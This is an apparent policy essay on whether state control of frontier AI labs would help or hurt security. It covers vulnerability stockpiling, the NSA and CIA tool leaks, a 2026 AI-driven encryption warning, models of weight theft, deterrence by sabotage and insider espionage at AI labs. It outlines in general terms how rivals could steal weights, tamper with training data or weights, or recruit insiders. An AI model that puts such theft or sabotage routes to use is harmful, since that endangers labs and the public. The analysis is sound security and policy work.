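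The government publishes little about the results. In its first public count, it reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but did not say how many it had kept secret. The charter also exempts from review some flaws that agencies obtain under agreements with partners. In 2016, under an earlier version of the rules, the FBI paid a contractor to open a dead attacker's iPhone. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

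State control would change who decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. A private lab that finds a flaw today can report it to the maker without a government board's approval. If the state owned the lab, the government would know of the flaw as soon as the lab's staff did, and the flaw would presumably have to go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). That could create a backlog, because officials read each submission and the board normally meets once a month, while a model could find more flaws in a week than the board could properly consider. Flaws would remain unrepaired while they awaited a decision.

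### How long a kept flaw stays exclusive

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on whether anyone else will find it. If the chance that someone else finds it is r each year, the chance that no one else has found it after t years is (1 − r)^t.

The best-known estimate of r comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND. From a study of more than 200 exploits and the flaws behind them, they estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. At that rate, a flaw has a 0.89 chance of remaining exclusive after two years. The true rate was probably higher, because a rival spy service that found the same flaw and kept quiet would not show up in the data. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, put rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year for browsers, Android phones and other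 heavily examined software.

Both estimates predate capable AI. The last row of the table uses a hypothetical rate of 50% to show what could happen once rivals also search with frontier models.

| Yearly chance that others find the flaw | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND, 2017) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 20% (upper figure in *Taking Stock*) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
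| 50% (hypothetical) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

An agency that holds many secret flaws is in a weaker position than the table suggests. Even at RAND's rate, an agency with 20 of them has only a 31% chance that no one else will find any of them within a year, if the discoveries are independent.

No one seems to have measured how often AI-assisted search rediscovers flaws each year, but some cases show that it happens. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux kernel's code, containing a flaw that he had already found by hand. The model found it in 8 of 100 attempts. That is a low rate for one attempt, but an attacker can make many, and o3 is far behind the models of late 2026. Also in 2025, Google said that its Big Sleep agent had used hints from threat intelligence to find a flaw in the SQLite database that only malicious hackers had known about. Google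 had it repaired before they could use it widely. A spy agency that had kept such a flaw secret would lose the use of it against updated systems, whether a rival or a defender found it.

AI does not necessarily raise the rate of overlap to 50%. If software contains a huge number of flaws, two searchers could each find thousands and seldom find the same one. If flaws are scarce, or if similar models tend to find the same ones first, the overlap will be large. Schneier asked in 2014, before AI could search for flaws, whether they are scarce or plentiful, and the answer probably differs between products. The answer also affects the value of disclosure, because repairing one flaw out of thousands does little to stop an attacker who can find another.

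Nobody has a comparable rate for code-breaking methods, but two cases are well known. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, secretly invented what is now called RSA encryption in 1973, and three academics invented it again in 1977. IBM's researchers knew by 1974 of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the American DES cipher against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Academics did not publish it until around 1990. The two secrets lasted about four and sixteen years, and the people who rediscovered them had no AI to help.

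### The Shadow Brokers

Other spies or criminals can also learn of a flaw by stealing the tools that exploit it. In August 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The most damaging was EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, which the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. After the agency learned of the loss, it reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

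On 12 May, attackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It used EternalBlue to spread without anyone clicking on anything, and it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million. The cost could have been much higher, but a security researcher found a way to halt the spread within hours.

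NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

The leaked tools were only partly responsible for this damage. Microsoft had released its patch before both attacks, but many victims had not installed it. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines, so it could spread to patched computers. Still, disclosure years earlier would have given administrators far more than two months to install the patch.

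Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Investigators found that an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, and an NSA employee, Nghia Pho, had each taken large amounts of secret material home. Both went to prison, though prosecutors did not charge either with supplying the Shadow Brokers. In August 2016, the month the Shadow Brokers began publishing, the Pentagon inspector general's office completed a report on the protections that the NSA had introduced after Snowden's leaks. The office found that the agency had not consistently locked its server racks, meaningfully cut the number of people with special access, or fully installed software to monitor them.

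The NSA may also have lost tools by using them. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group was using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the first Shadow Brokers release. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traces of an American attack, which tighter security at the NSA would not have prevented.

### Vault 7

An insider caused the CIA's loss. In the spring of 2016 Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had fallen out with colleagues and managers, copied the files of the unit that built the agency's hacking tools. He sent them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them under the name Vault 7 on 7 March 2017. The files described ways to break into phones, computers and a Samsung television.

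A CIA task force reviewed the loss in October 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released parts of its report in 2020. The task force estimated that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It could not be more precise because the system did not record what users did. Staff shared administrator passwords, the unit had no effective controls on removable drives, and most of its sensitive tools were not restricted to the people who needed them. Users could access old material indefinitely. The task force concluded that the unit had put building weapons ahead of protecting its own systems.

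The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published the files about a year later. The task force wrote that the agency might still not have known if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state that kept them secret. A foreign service could then have used the tools itself, or watched for them on its own networks and fed false material to the Americans using them.

No worm on the scale of WannaCry came from Vault 7, partly because WikiLeaks withheld much of the working code. The leak mostly damaged American spying. Prosecutors said the theft put CIA personnel at risk and cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2020 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 used the published files to blame the CIA for an 11-year hacking campaign against Chinese targets. In 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes, including possession of child abuse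 images.

Both agencies employed vetted people on classified networks, and their reviewers found problems with ordinary safeguards such as locks, passwords and monitoring. AI would make the same lapses more damaging, since each compartment could hold many more secret software flaws. A thief who took a specially trained model along with the tools could keep finding new flaws after companies had fixed all the known ones.

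### The encryption warning of December 2026

In late 2026 two private labs found weaknesses that an intelligence agency might well have wanted to keep secret. On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand both today's computers and future quantum ones. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which the agency said frontier AI labs had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA advised operators who cannot upgrade a system at once to isolate and monitor it.

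The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes them as saying that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems. They did not name the affected systems. They expect such capabilities to spread to criminals and American adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Tangermann's headline that labs have "broken" major protocols therefore goes further than anything the agencies confirmed.

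The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Upgrading the encryption protects future messages but not the copies a rival already holds, whereas repairing a flaw in Windows shuts out the attacker.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

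They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, this would be a case of rediscovery within months. Even if they had not, two competitors made serious progress on the same problem at about the same time, so a third lab might soon do the same.

One of the papers Anthropic published two days before the NSA's warning described a quantum attack on lattice problems, the kind of mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. Independent researchers told NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. A US official confirmed that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

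Mixing openness with secrecy also caused trouble. Rumours that AI had broken modern encryption spread before the lattice papers came out. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". After the NSA's warning, the chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the world's web traffic, wrote that his company had been briefed on "a big deal" and could not give all the details, according to Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

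The NSA had reportedly sought tighter control weeks before the public warning, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, attributes this to unnamed people who spoke to the New York Times. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it when he wrote. The NSA has also spent months testing encryption standards with AI and is keeping the results secret, according to Cornelißen (2026), who also relays the Times report in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*.

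### What a state-controlled lab might have done

A state-controlled lab could have kept the discovery secret, and its officials would have had serious reasons to. The NSA presumably has its own archive of foreign messages it cannot yet read. A secret method might decrypt some of them, and would keep working on new traffic until the targets changed their encryption. Announcing the discovery would also help rivals, even if the announcement left out the method, because they would learn that one exists. Replacing encryption takes years. An executive order of June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for replacing it in certain uses in the government's most valuable systems, according to *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (The White House, 2026). An attacker who worked out the method from a public warning could exploit any systems that had not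 yet been updated.

Users can sometimes be protected from an attack that is kept secret. IBM and the NSA strengthened DES against an attack they did not reveal. They could do this because DES was a new design that nobody depended on yet. The encryption that the labs examined in 2026 is already in use across the internet, and replacing it everywhere would require telling thousands of companies that they had to act.

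Slow repair is also a reason not to wait. Suppose replacement takes three years and rivals have a 50% chance each year of finding the method. If the government issues a warning at once, the chance that the method stays exclusive until the work is finished is about 13%. If it spies for two years first, the method has to stay exclusive for five years, and the chance falls to 3%. At RAND's old rate for software flaws, the figures would be 84% and 75%, so waiting would look much less reckless. The right rate for mathematical discoveries is unknown, but the government itself predicts that these capabilities will spread, so RAND's lower rate is hard to rely on.

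Theft would be a danger too, since a mathematical attack might fit in a few pages or in an employee's memory. Private labs face the same danger, and CBS News notes that thieves may target the findings these labs now hold. But once a weakness is disclosed, it loses value to thieves as the world replaces the affected encryption, so a state that kept it secret would leave it worth stealing for longer.

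Secrecy would also cut the lab off from outside experts who could check its work. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only this makes it trustworthy. OpenAI and Anthropic cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The labs have a commercial interest in this argument, since it lets them continue their research, but it is still persuasive when Chinese companies have capable models of their own.

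A state lab might still have disclosed the weaknesses. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked cryptographic certificates, which it could have used for spying. In 2026 the private labs told the government before the public, so officials could in principle have used the weaknesses in the meantime. But the government was limited because two companies already knew, and it could not be sure that both would keep quiet. The companies also had reason to want a repair because they needed to protect their own systems, which they now plan to finish upgrading in the first half of 2027.

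In a state-owned lab, the decision to disclose a flaw or keep it secret would probably go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), with the NSA as secretariat and the lab's researchers legally bound to secrecy. If the VEP's review board chose to keep a code-breaking method secret, the public would hear nothing. Banks and hospitals could not tell whether the lab had found no weakness in their encryption or had found one and was using it.

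## Whether one national project is easier or harder to rob than several companies

A national project would gather the best model, the methods behind it and perhaps a store of secret software flaws in one organisation. A thief would gain more from a single break-in, but the government would have only one organisation to guard. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) examines this trade-off. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote it as a rough research note for Forethought, a research organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

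Davidson and Hadshar compare several Western companies with a single project, which a government could create by merging the companies or by shutting down all but the leader. They count a project as single if it alone does pre-training, the long first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities. Companies that each train their own models count as several projects, even under strict regulation.

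### Fewer systems, stronger attacks

A single project would have a smaller attack surface than several companies. Three companies have three sets of servers, suppliers and security staff, and a thief who wants a frontier model can look for a mistake in any of them. Merging them would leave one set, and perhaps fewer models to guard. The merged project would also have more to spend on security than any single company, and close ties to the government would give it access to the state's best protection. Other things being equal, Forethought expects a single project to be more secure.

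A single project could provoke more serious attacks than several companies would. The attacks might also start earlier, leaving less time to build defences.

Merging several projects into one would reduce the number of security systems, but the number of employees and buildings would depend on the size of the whole effort. In a reply to a reader, Davidson and Hadshar imagine three labs with 100 employees each. If the government merged them and increased funding to beat China, the new project might employ 1,000 people instead of 300. A foreign intelligence service could try to recruit or deceive any of them, so the merged project might offer more ways in than the three labs.

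The government could also protect several companies without merging them, by providing strong security itself or requiring them to meet strong security standards. The companies would have a large commercial incentive to comply, although Forethought notes that officials might find the standards hard to audit. Research could make strong security cheaper for everyone.

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that rivals would want them more, and that nobody can yet say which effect would be larger. They lean against centralisation overall because it would concentrate power, not for security reasons. They add that they are not security experts, and that good enough security might be possible for one project but not for several.

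Forethought thinks, with a little more confidence, that centralisation is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading to many groups than to stop China from stealing them. Better security shuts out the weakest thieves first. A criminal gang that could break into a private lab might fail against government-grade defences, however much it wanted the weights. China has far more skill and money, and in a race with the United States it would have a stronger motive than anyone else.

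RAND's security levels help explain why China is different, since SL4 is meant to stop only a leading state's routine operations. A company at SL4 might be safe from Chinese intelligence while it was one target among many. If Washington made it the national project and Beijing made it a top target, the same defences might no longer be enough.

### Objections and replies

Several readers on the forum LessWrong, where the analysis also appeared, thought it underestimated the security benefits of a merger. One argued that a group of companies is only as secure as its weakest member, and that each extra lab adds people who might talk or spy. Davidson and Hadshar replied that several companies don't need to be as secure as a single project, as long as they are all secure enough. They expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4 and perhaps SL5. That was a guess, and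 if the reports from late 2026 are right, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has got past SL3.

Another reader illustrated the weakest-link argument with numbers. If a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project, and dividing the effort among three labs lowers the chance against each to 33%, the chance of robbing at least one is still 70%. For three labs to be as safe as the single project, the chance against each would have to fall to about 21%. The reader acknowledged that the numbers were made up and that assuming three equally good models was unrealistic.

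A third objection was that the analysis mixed up two effects. On this view, if a company and a national project have equally capable models, a rival should want both equally, and the project's better security makes theft less likely. Centralisation might also produce a powerful model sooner, but that is a separate effect. Davidson and Hadshar answered that the decision to centralise would itself influence Chinese leaders, because it would suggest that the US government sees AGI as decisive and intends to use it to dominate. They accepted the reader's suggestion to replace "incentive" with "motivation", since the effect depends on how Chinese leaders interpret American intentions as well as on what the model could do for them.

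Much of the disagreement is about what determines how hard spies try to steal a model. If only the model's abilities matter, the better defences that come with a merger should make one national project harder to rob than several companies. If political signals matter too, a merger could provoke more spying, which would offset some of that benefit.

One reader also pointed out that an earlier theft would yield a weaker model and so do less harm. Davidson and Hadshar replied that they were not confident strong security would be in place before models became dangerous. Their answer looks better now than it did then, because models can already find serious software flaws while the leading labs reportedly remain exposed to state hackers. The same reader asked why stronger defences wouldn't deter China too. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that stronger defences would deter China to some extent, but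 thought that a skilled intelligence service would be less discouraged than others, and that China might see theft as its only way to avoid losing the race.

### A simple model of theft

Simple arithmetic shows how good a single project's security would have to be. Suppose three companies have comparable weights, and each has a 10% chance per year of losing them to a thief. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

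1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%.

A thief who already has one of three comparable models gains little from a second, so a national project should be compared with the chance that at least one of the three companies is robbed in a given year, which is 27%. The national project is safer only if its own yearly chance of theft is lower than that, though it could still be more than twice as high as any one company's.

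However, a theft from the national project might be worth more. The project could train a stronger model by pooling the companies' chips, and might have tuned it on classified material. If a theft from it is worth 1.5 times as much to the thief, the break-even value falls to 0.271 / 1.5, or about 18%. In general, the single project does better if

q < [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / v,

where q is its yearly chance of theft, p is the chance for each of n companies, and v is the value of a theft from the project relative to a theft from a company.

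All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published a measured rate of theft. Even the security ratings in the Financial Times' December report came from outside the labs. Anthropic said RAND made them without access to its systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The table shows how the break-even value changes with the assumptions.

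| Assumption about the three companies | Chance of at least one theft (break-even for one project) | Break-even if a theft from the project is worth 1.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% each, independent attacks | 27.1% | 18.1% |
| 10% each, including a 5% chance of one attack that exposes all three | 19.2% | 12.8% |
| 10% each, and every successful attack exposes all three | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 2%, 3% and 25%, independent attacks | 28.7% | 19.1% |
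| 4% each after the state improves their security, independent attacks | 11.5% | 7.7% |

The second and third rows drop the assumption that attacks are independent. AI companies use some of the same chips, cloud services and office software, so a single flaw could expose several of them at once. If each of the three companies has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is between 10%, if all three always lose their weights together, and 30%, if no two ever lose them in the same year. The figure for independent attacks is near the top of this range. Linked attacks therefore tend to weaken the case for a merger, because three companies that share a weakness are already somewhat like a single target, although a successful attack on that weakness gives the thief three models.

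In the fourth row, the average risk is still 10%, but one company is much weaker than the others, as the readers feared. The chance of at least one theft rises only slightly, to 29%, and most of it comes from the weak company. If the government cut that company's risk to 3%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 8% without any merger. The last row shows the effect of helping all three companies. A national project might look safer than today's companies and still be less safe than the same companies with state protection.

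The model doesn't account for one company being far ahead. In that case, thefts from the other two matter less, and a merger would remove less risk. The model also covers only the theft of weights. A researcher at one company today knows mainly that company's methods, but a merged project would have reason to combine the best methods of all three. A single spy might then learn all of them, unless managers kept the teams apart.

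### How state control changes a rival's motives

The model treats the chance of theft as fixed, but it depends partly on how hard a rival tries. An intelligence service risks losing an agent or a secret software flaw each time it uses one, so it will probably save the best for targets that its political leaders care about. A government that takes over an AI lab shows that it expects the lab's AI to affect national power. That could persuade a rival's leaders to approve operations that would not have seemed worthwhile against a company, such as placing an agent who needs years to reach a useful position.

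Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect an American national project to alarm other countries. They think it could push China into an arms race or into threatening sabotage. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, and they also regard a national project as very dangerous for other reasons. Other countries' response might depend on the project's purpose. Davidson and Hadshar agreed with a reader that a project to make AI safe would be a different case, but thought a project to beat China was much more likely.

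American officials have already sent some of these signals without taking over any lab. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Since then the president has put the head of American intelligence in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Beijing would therefore learn less from a formal takeover now than it would have in 2024.

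State control would also make stealing trade secrets harder to distinguish from spying on a government. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would use hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The agreement didn't cover spying for national security, which both governments practise. When reports of Chinese break-ins at American agencies appeared in December 2026, Trump responded, "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. If the government owned the weights, a rival could more easily justify stealing them as ordinary espionage. But Washington might retaliate more severely for an attack on its own facility than for one on a company, which could deter a cautious rival.

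### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that cannot steal a model, or doubts that a stolen copy would let it catch up, might try to stop the project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could deter states from trying to dominate through AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

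Their argument starts with a state that is close to building superintelligence. The state could lose control of the AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control and be able to dominate all the others. Either outcome would threaten its rivals, so they would have reason to disable the project before it was finished. A state that expects this should be reluctant to start such a project.

The rival could begin with espionage to find out what to attack. It could then move to covert sabotage, with an insider tampering with the training data or weights, or hackers making the chips fail more often. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If secrecy no longer worked, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. It could then bomb the data centre, or threaten targets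 that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation. They say one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. Training runs also produce unpredictable results even when nobody interferes, which makes sabotage harder to detect. A state could bury its data centre to protect it from missiles, but construction might take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still attack it.

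*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against a Manhattan Project for AI. Satellites could easily spot a large compound in the American desert, many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would be unlikely to wait quietly while the United States finished. To keep the threat of sabotage from leading to war, the paper recommends that states build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate. It also recommends inspections, so that a rival can tell an attempt at superintelligence from a facility that runs consumer chatbots.

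Merging several companies into one national project could make the weights harder to steal but the whole programme easier to sabotage. A thief needs to rob only one of three comparable companies, but a saboteur who wants to stop American progress has to disable all three. If the saboteur has an independent 10% chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all three is 0.1%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same defences. The real difference would be smaller, because the companies share some suppliers and electricity grids, and because disabling only the leader could still do a lot of harm.

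Barnett and Scher doubt that deterrence by sabotage would be stable. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere with one another's projects. Rivals can probably see large projects today because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under this kind of deterrence, although they give a US national project the same rating.

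*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better monitoring, perhaps with the help of AI, could make covert sabotage much harder. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. This is a serious problem for state control, because the security that protects a project's weights from theft would also remove a rival's least violent options. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. But a government that had taken over its labs to protect them would find it very hard to accept that its rivals must remain able to disrupt them.

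Secrecy can also make sabotage a weaker deterrent. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and a lab with a disappointing training run may be unable to tell an attack from a bug. A real attack might then slow the lab without deterring its government, or officials might blame a rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate.

A rival that feared superintelligence would have reason to sabotage a private lab too. Hendrycks and colleagues say that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own. State control would make the project's purpose clearer and give the rival fewer targets.

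### Spying on private labs now

It is difficult to test whether a declared state programme would attract more spies, because no government has declared a single, national frontier AI project and good spies often go undetected. From what is known, private labs already seem to attract a good deal of espionage.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which the head of Strider says that Big Tech is targeted "in the same way" as countries. Strider studies state-backed threats, so its business benefits from that view. Anthropic gave firmer evidence in a filing with the American financial regulator before its stock-market listing in November 2026. It told investors that applicants with false identities had targeted it, that it expected more of them, and that state-backed actors might put pressure on its staff. Companies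 tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but Anthropic said the false applications had already happened.

Spies also seem to be interested in the people around the labs. Stan (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that the security company Proofpoint found a China-aligned group had posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Those experts are unlikely to have had any model weights, so the hackers may have wanted to know what Washington was planning. That information would be even more valuable if the government ran the labs.

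Some of the best-known cases are weaker evidence of spying by foreign governments than they first appear. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that staff used for confidential discussions. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* mentions no link to a foreign state, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights or source code. In March 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while he secretly worked with two companies in China. The charges reported in ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* describe a man pursuing his own business career and don't show that Chinese intelligence directed him.

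Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, made the boldest claim. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he said he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside the two companies. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* notes that he offered no evidence. His experience at the labs makes the claim worth investigating, but his 90% figure isn't a measurement.

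Government systems attract spies too. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected links to China had used an AI tool to break into systems at several agencies, including the FBI. Gulf News also describes a breach at the CIA, but that system was unclassified and held material for analysing public information. The extent of the damage is unclear, and these cases are weak evidence of how well a classified system would protect model weights. Secret state programmes can also attract spies, as the Manhattan Project did when Soviet agents infiltrated it.

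The evidence shows that private ownership does not keep foreign spies away, so they would not be starting from no interest if a national project were created. It does not show how much harder they would then try, because none of these cases reveals a state service using its best methods against a lab. Suppose, in the earlier model, that better defences cut a national project's yearly chance of theft to 9% at today's level of effort, and that a theft from it was worth 1.5 times as much. Extra attention from China would have to double that chance, to about 18%, before the project did worse than three companies at 10% each. That seems unlikely if the labs are already among Beijing's top targets, but quite possible if Chinese intelligence has so far treated them as routine ones. If the state had instead cut each company's risk to 4%, the project would already be the worse choice at 9%, even if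 China tried no harder.

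## Recruiting, vetting and keeping people

A foreign intelligence service that wants a lab's secrets can look for someone who already has access to them. Network defences can't stop a researcher from leaving with a training method in her head, and an administrator may be able to copy the model weights. AI systems can be insiders too, but a spy can befriend, pay or threaten a person. State control would change who works on frontier AI, how thoroughly their employer checks them and how they feel about the job.

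### How a foreign service gains an insider

Intelligence officers usually recruit in stages. They find people with access, learn what they want or fear, build a relationship, and ask for something harmless before asking for a secret. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in 2020 to working in the United States as an illegal agent of China. He had advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and, according to the Justice Department, received more than 400 CVs, 90% of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. He passed promising ones to Chinese intelligence. Clearances are meant to keep spies out, but they can also help a recruiter identify people worth approaching.

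Staff at a leading lab are often rich on paper through their shares, so a bribe would have to be large, though a foreign employer can legally offer a fortune. If the state took over the companies and paid nothing for them, as Ackerman proposes, employees would lose that wealth, and American civil servants rarely earn more than about $200,000 a year. Clearance investigators look at debts and unexplained spending, which helps them find people in financial trouble but not someone who lives comfortably and feels cheated of millions.

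Others act from conviction. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. About a dozen reportedly resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. These employees protested openly and did not spy for anyone. Still, many AI researchers who will work for a company might not work for an army. Some would quit after a state takeover, taking what they know with them. Others might stay for the science while objecting to their new employer, and a few of them might leak information.

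A grievance can lead someone to leak without any political motive, as it apparently did for the CIA programmer behind the Vault 7 leak. Under state control, people who joined a start-up could face new managers, a ban on publishing and regular lie-detector tests. AI lab employees have also shown that they will act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. A government that took over a lab against the wishes of its staff would create discontent among the people it most needed to trust.

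Vetting may do more against blackmail. If an employee has already told investigators about an affair or past drug use, and the investigators have accepted it, a foreign service can't threaten to tell them. But employees who expect to lose their clearance, and so their job, if they are honest have a reason to hide things.

Pressure through family abroad is harder to remove. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can threaten a researcher's parents even if the researcher has no sympathy for Beijing. American investigators can ask about foreign relatives and watch for signs of pressure, but they cannot protect people in China.

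The best data on spies' motives come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Katherine Herbig analysed 173 people who had spied or tried to since 1947, and a 2017 update raised the number to 209. Money was a leading motive in the 1980s, but those who began after 1990 were more likely to have divided loyalties. Of this later group, 80% received no payment, two thirds volunteered, and 37% had no clearance. A lab that watched only for bribes and foreign recruiters would have missed many of them. But the figures cover only people whom investigators identified, and they are less likely to include agents whom a careful intelligence service handled well.

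### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The most detailed public case of a suspected human insider at a frontier lab began at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. No court has tried it yet, and most of what is known about the defendant, Abdulrahman Alfozan, comes from prosecutors.

Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who studied at MIT and joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder around 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies the device as a thumb-sized circuit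 board with a microphone and a memory card, from a Chinese manufacturer. Hobbyists can buy such boards cheaply, so the place of manufacture is not evidence of who was behind it.

Office cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it or attend meetings there. ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* gives more details from the complaint. He had allegedly searched OpenAI's internal systems for executives' calendars and meeting rooms, and someone had used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and inspected the area around the television. Later that day, security staff searched a bag he had left elsewhere in the building and found a second, similar recorder.

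The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. They did not charge him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

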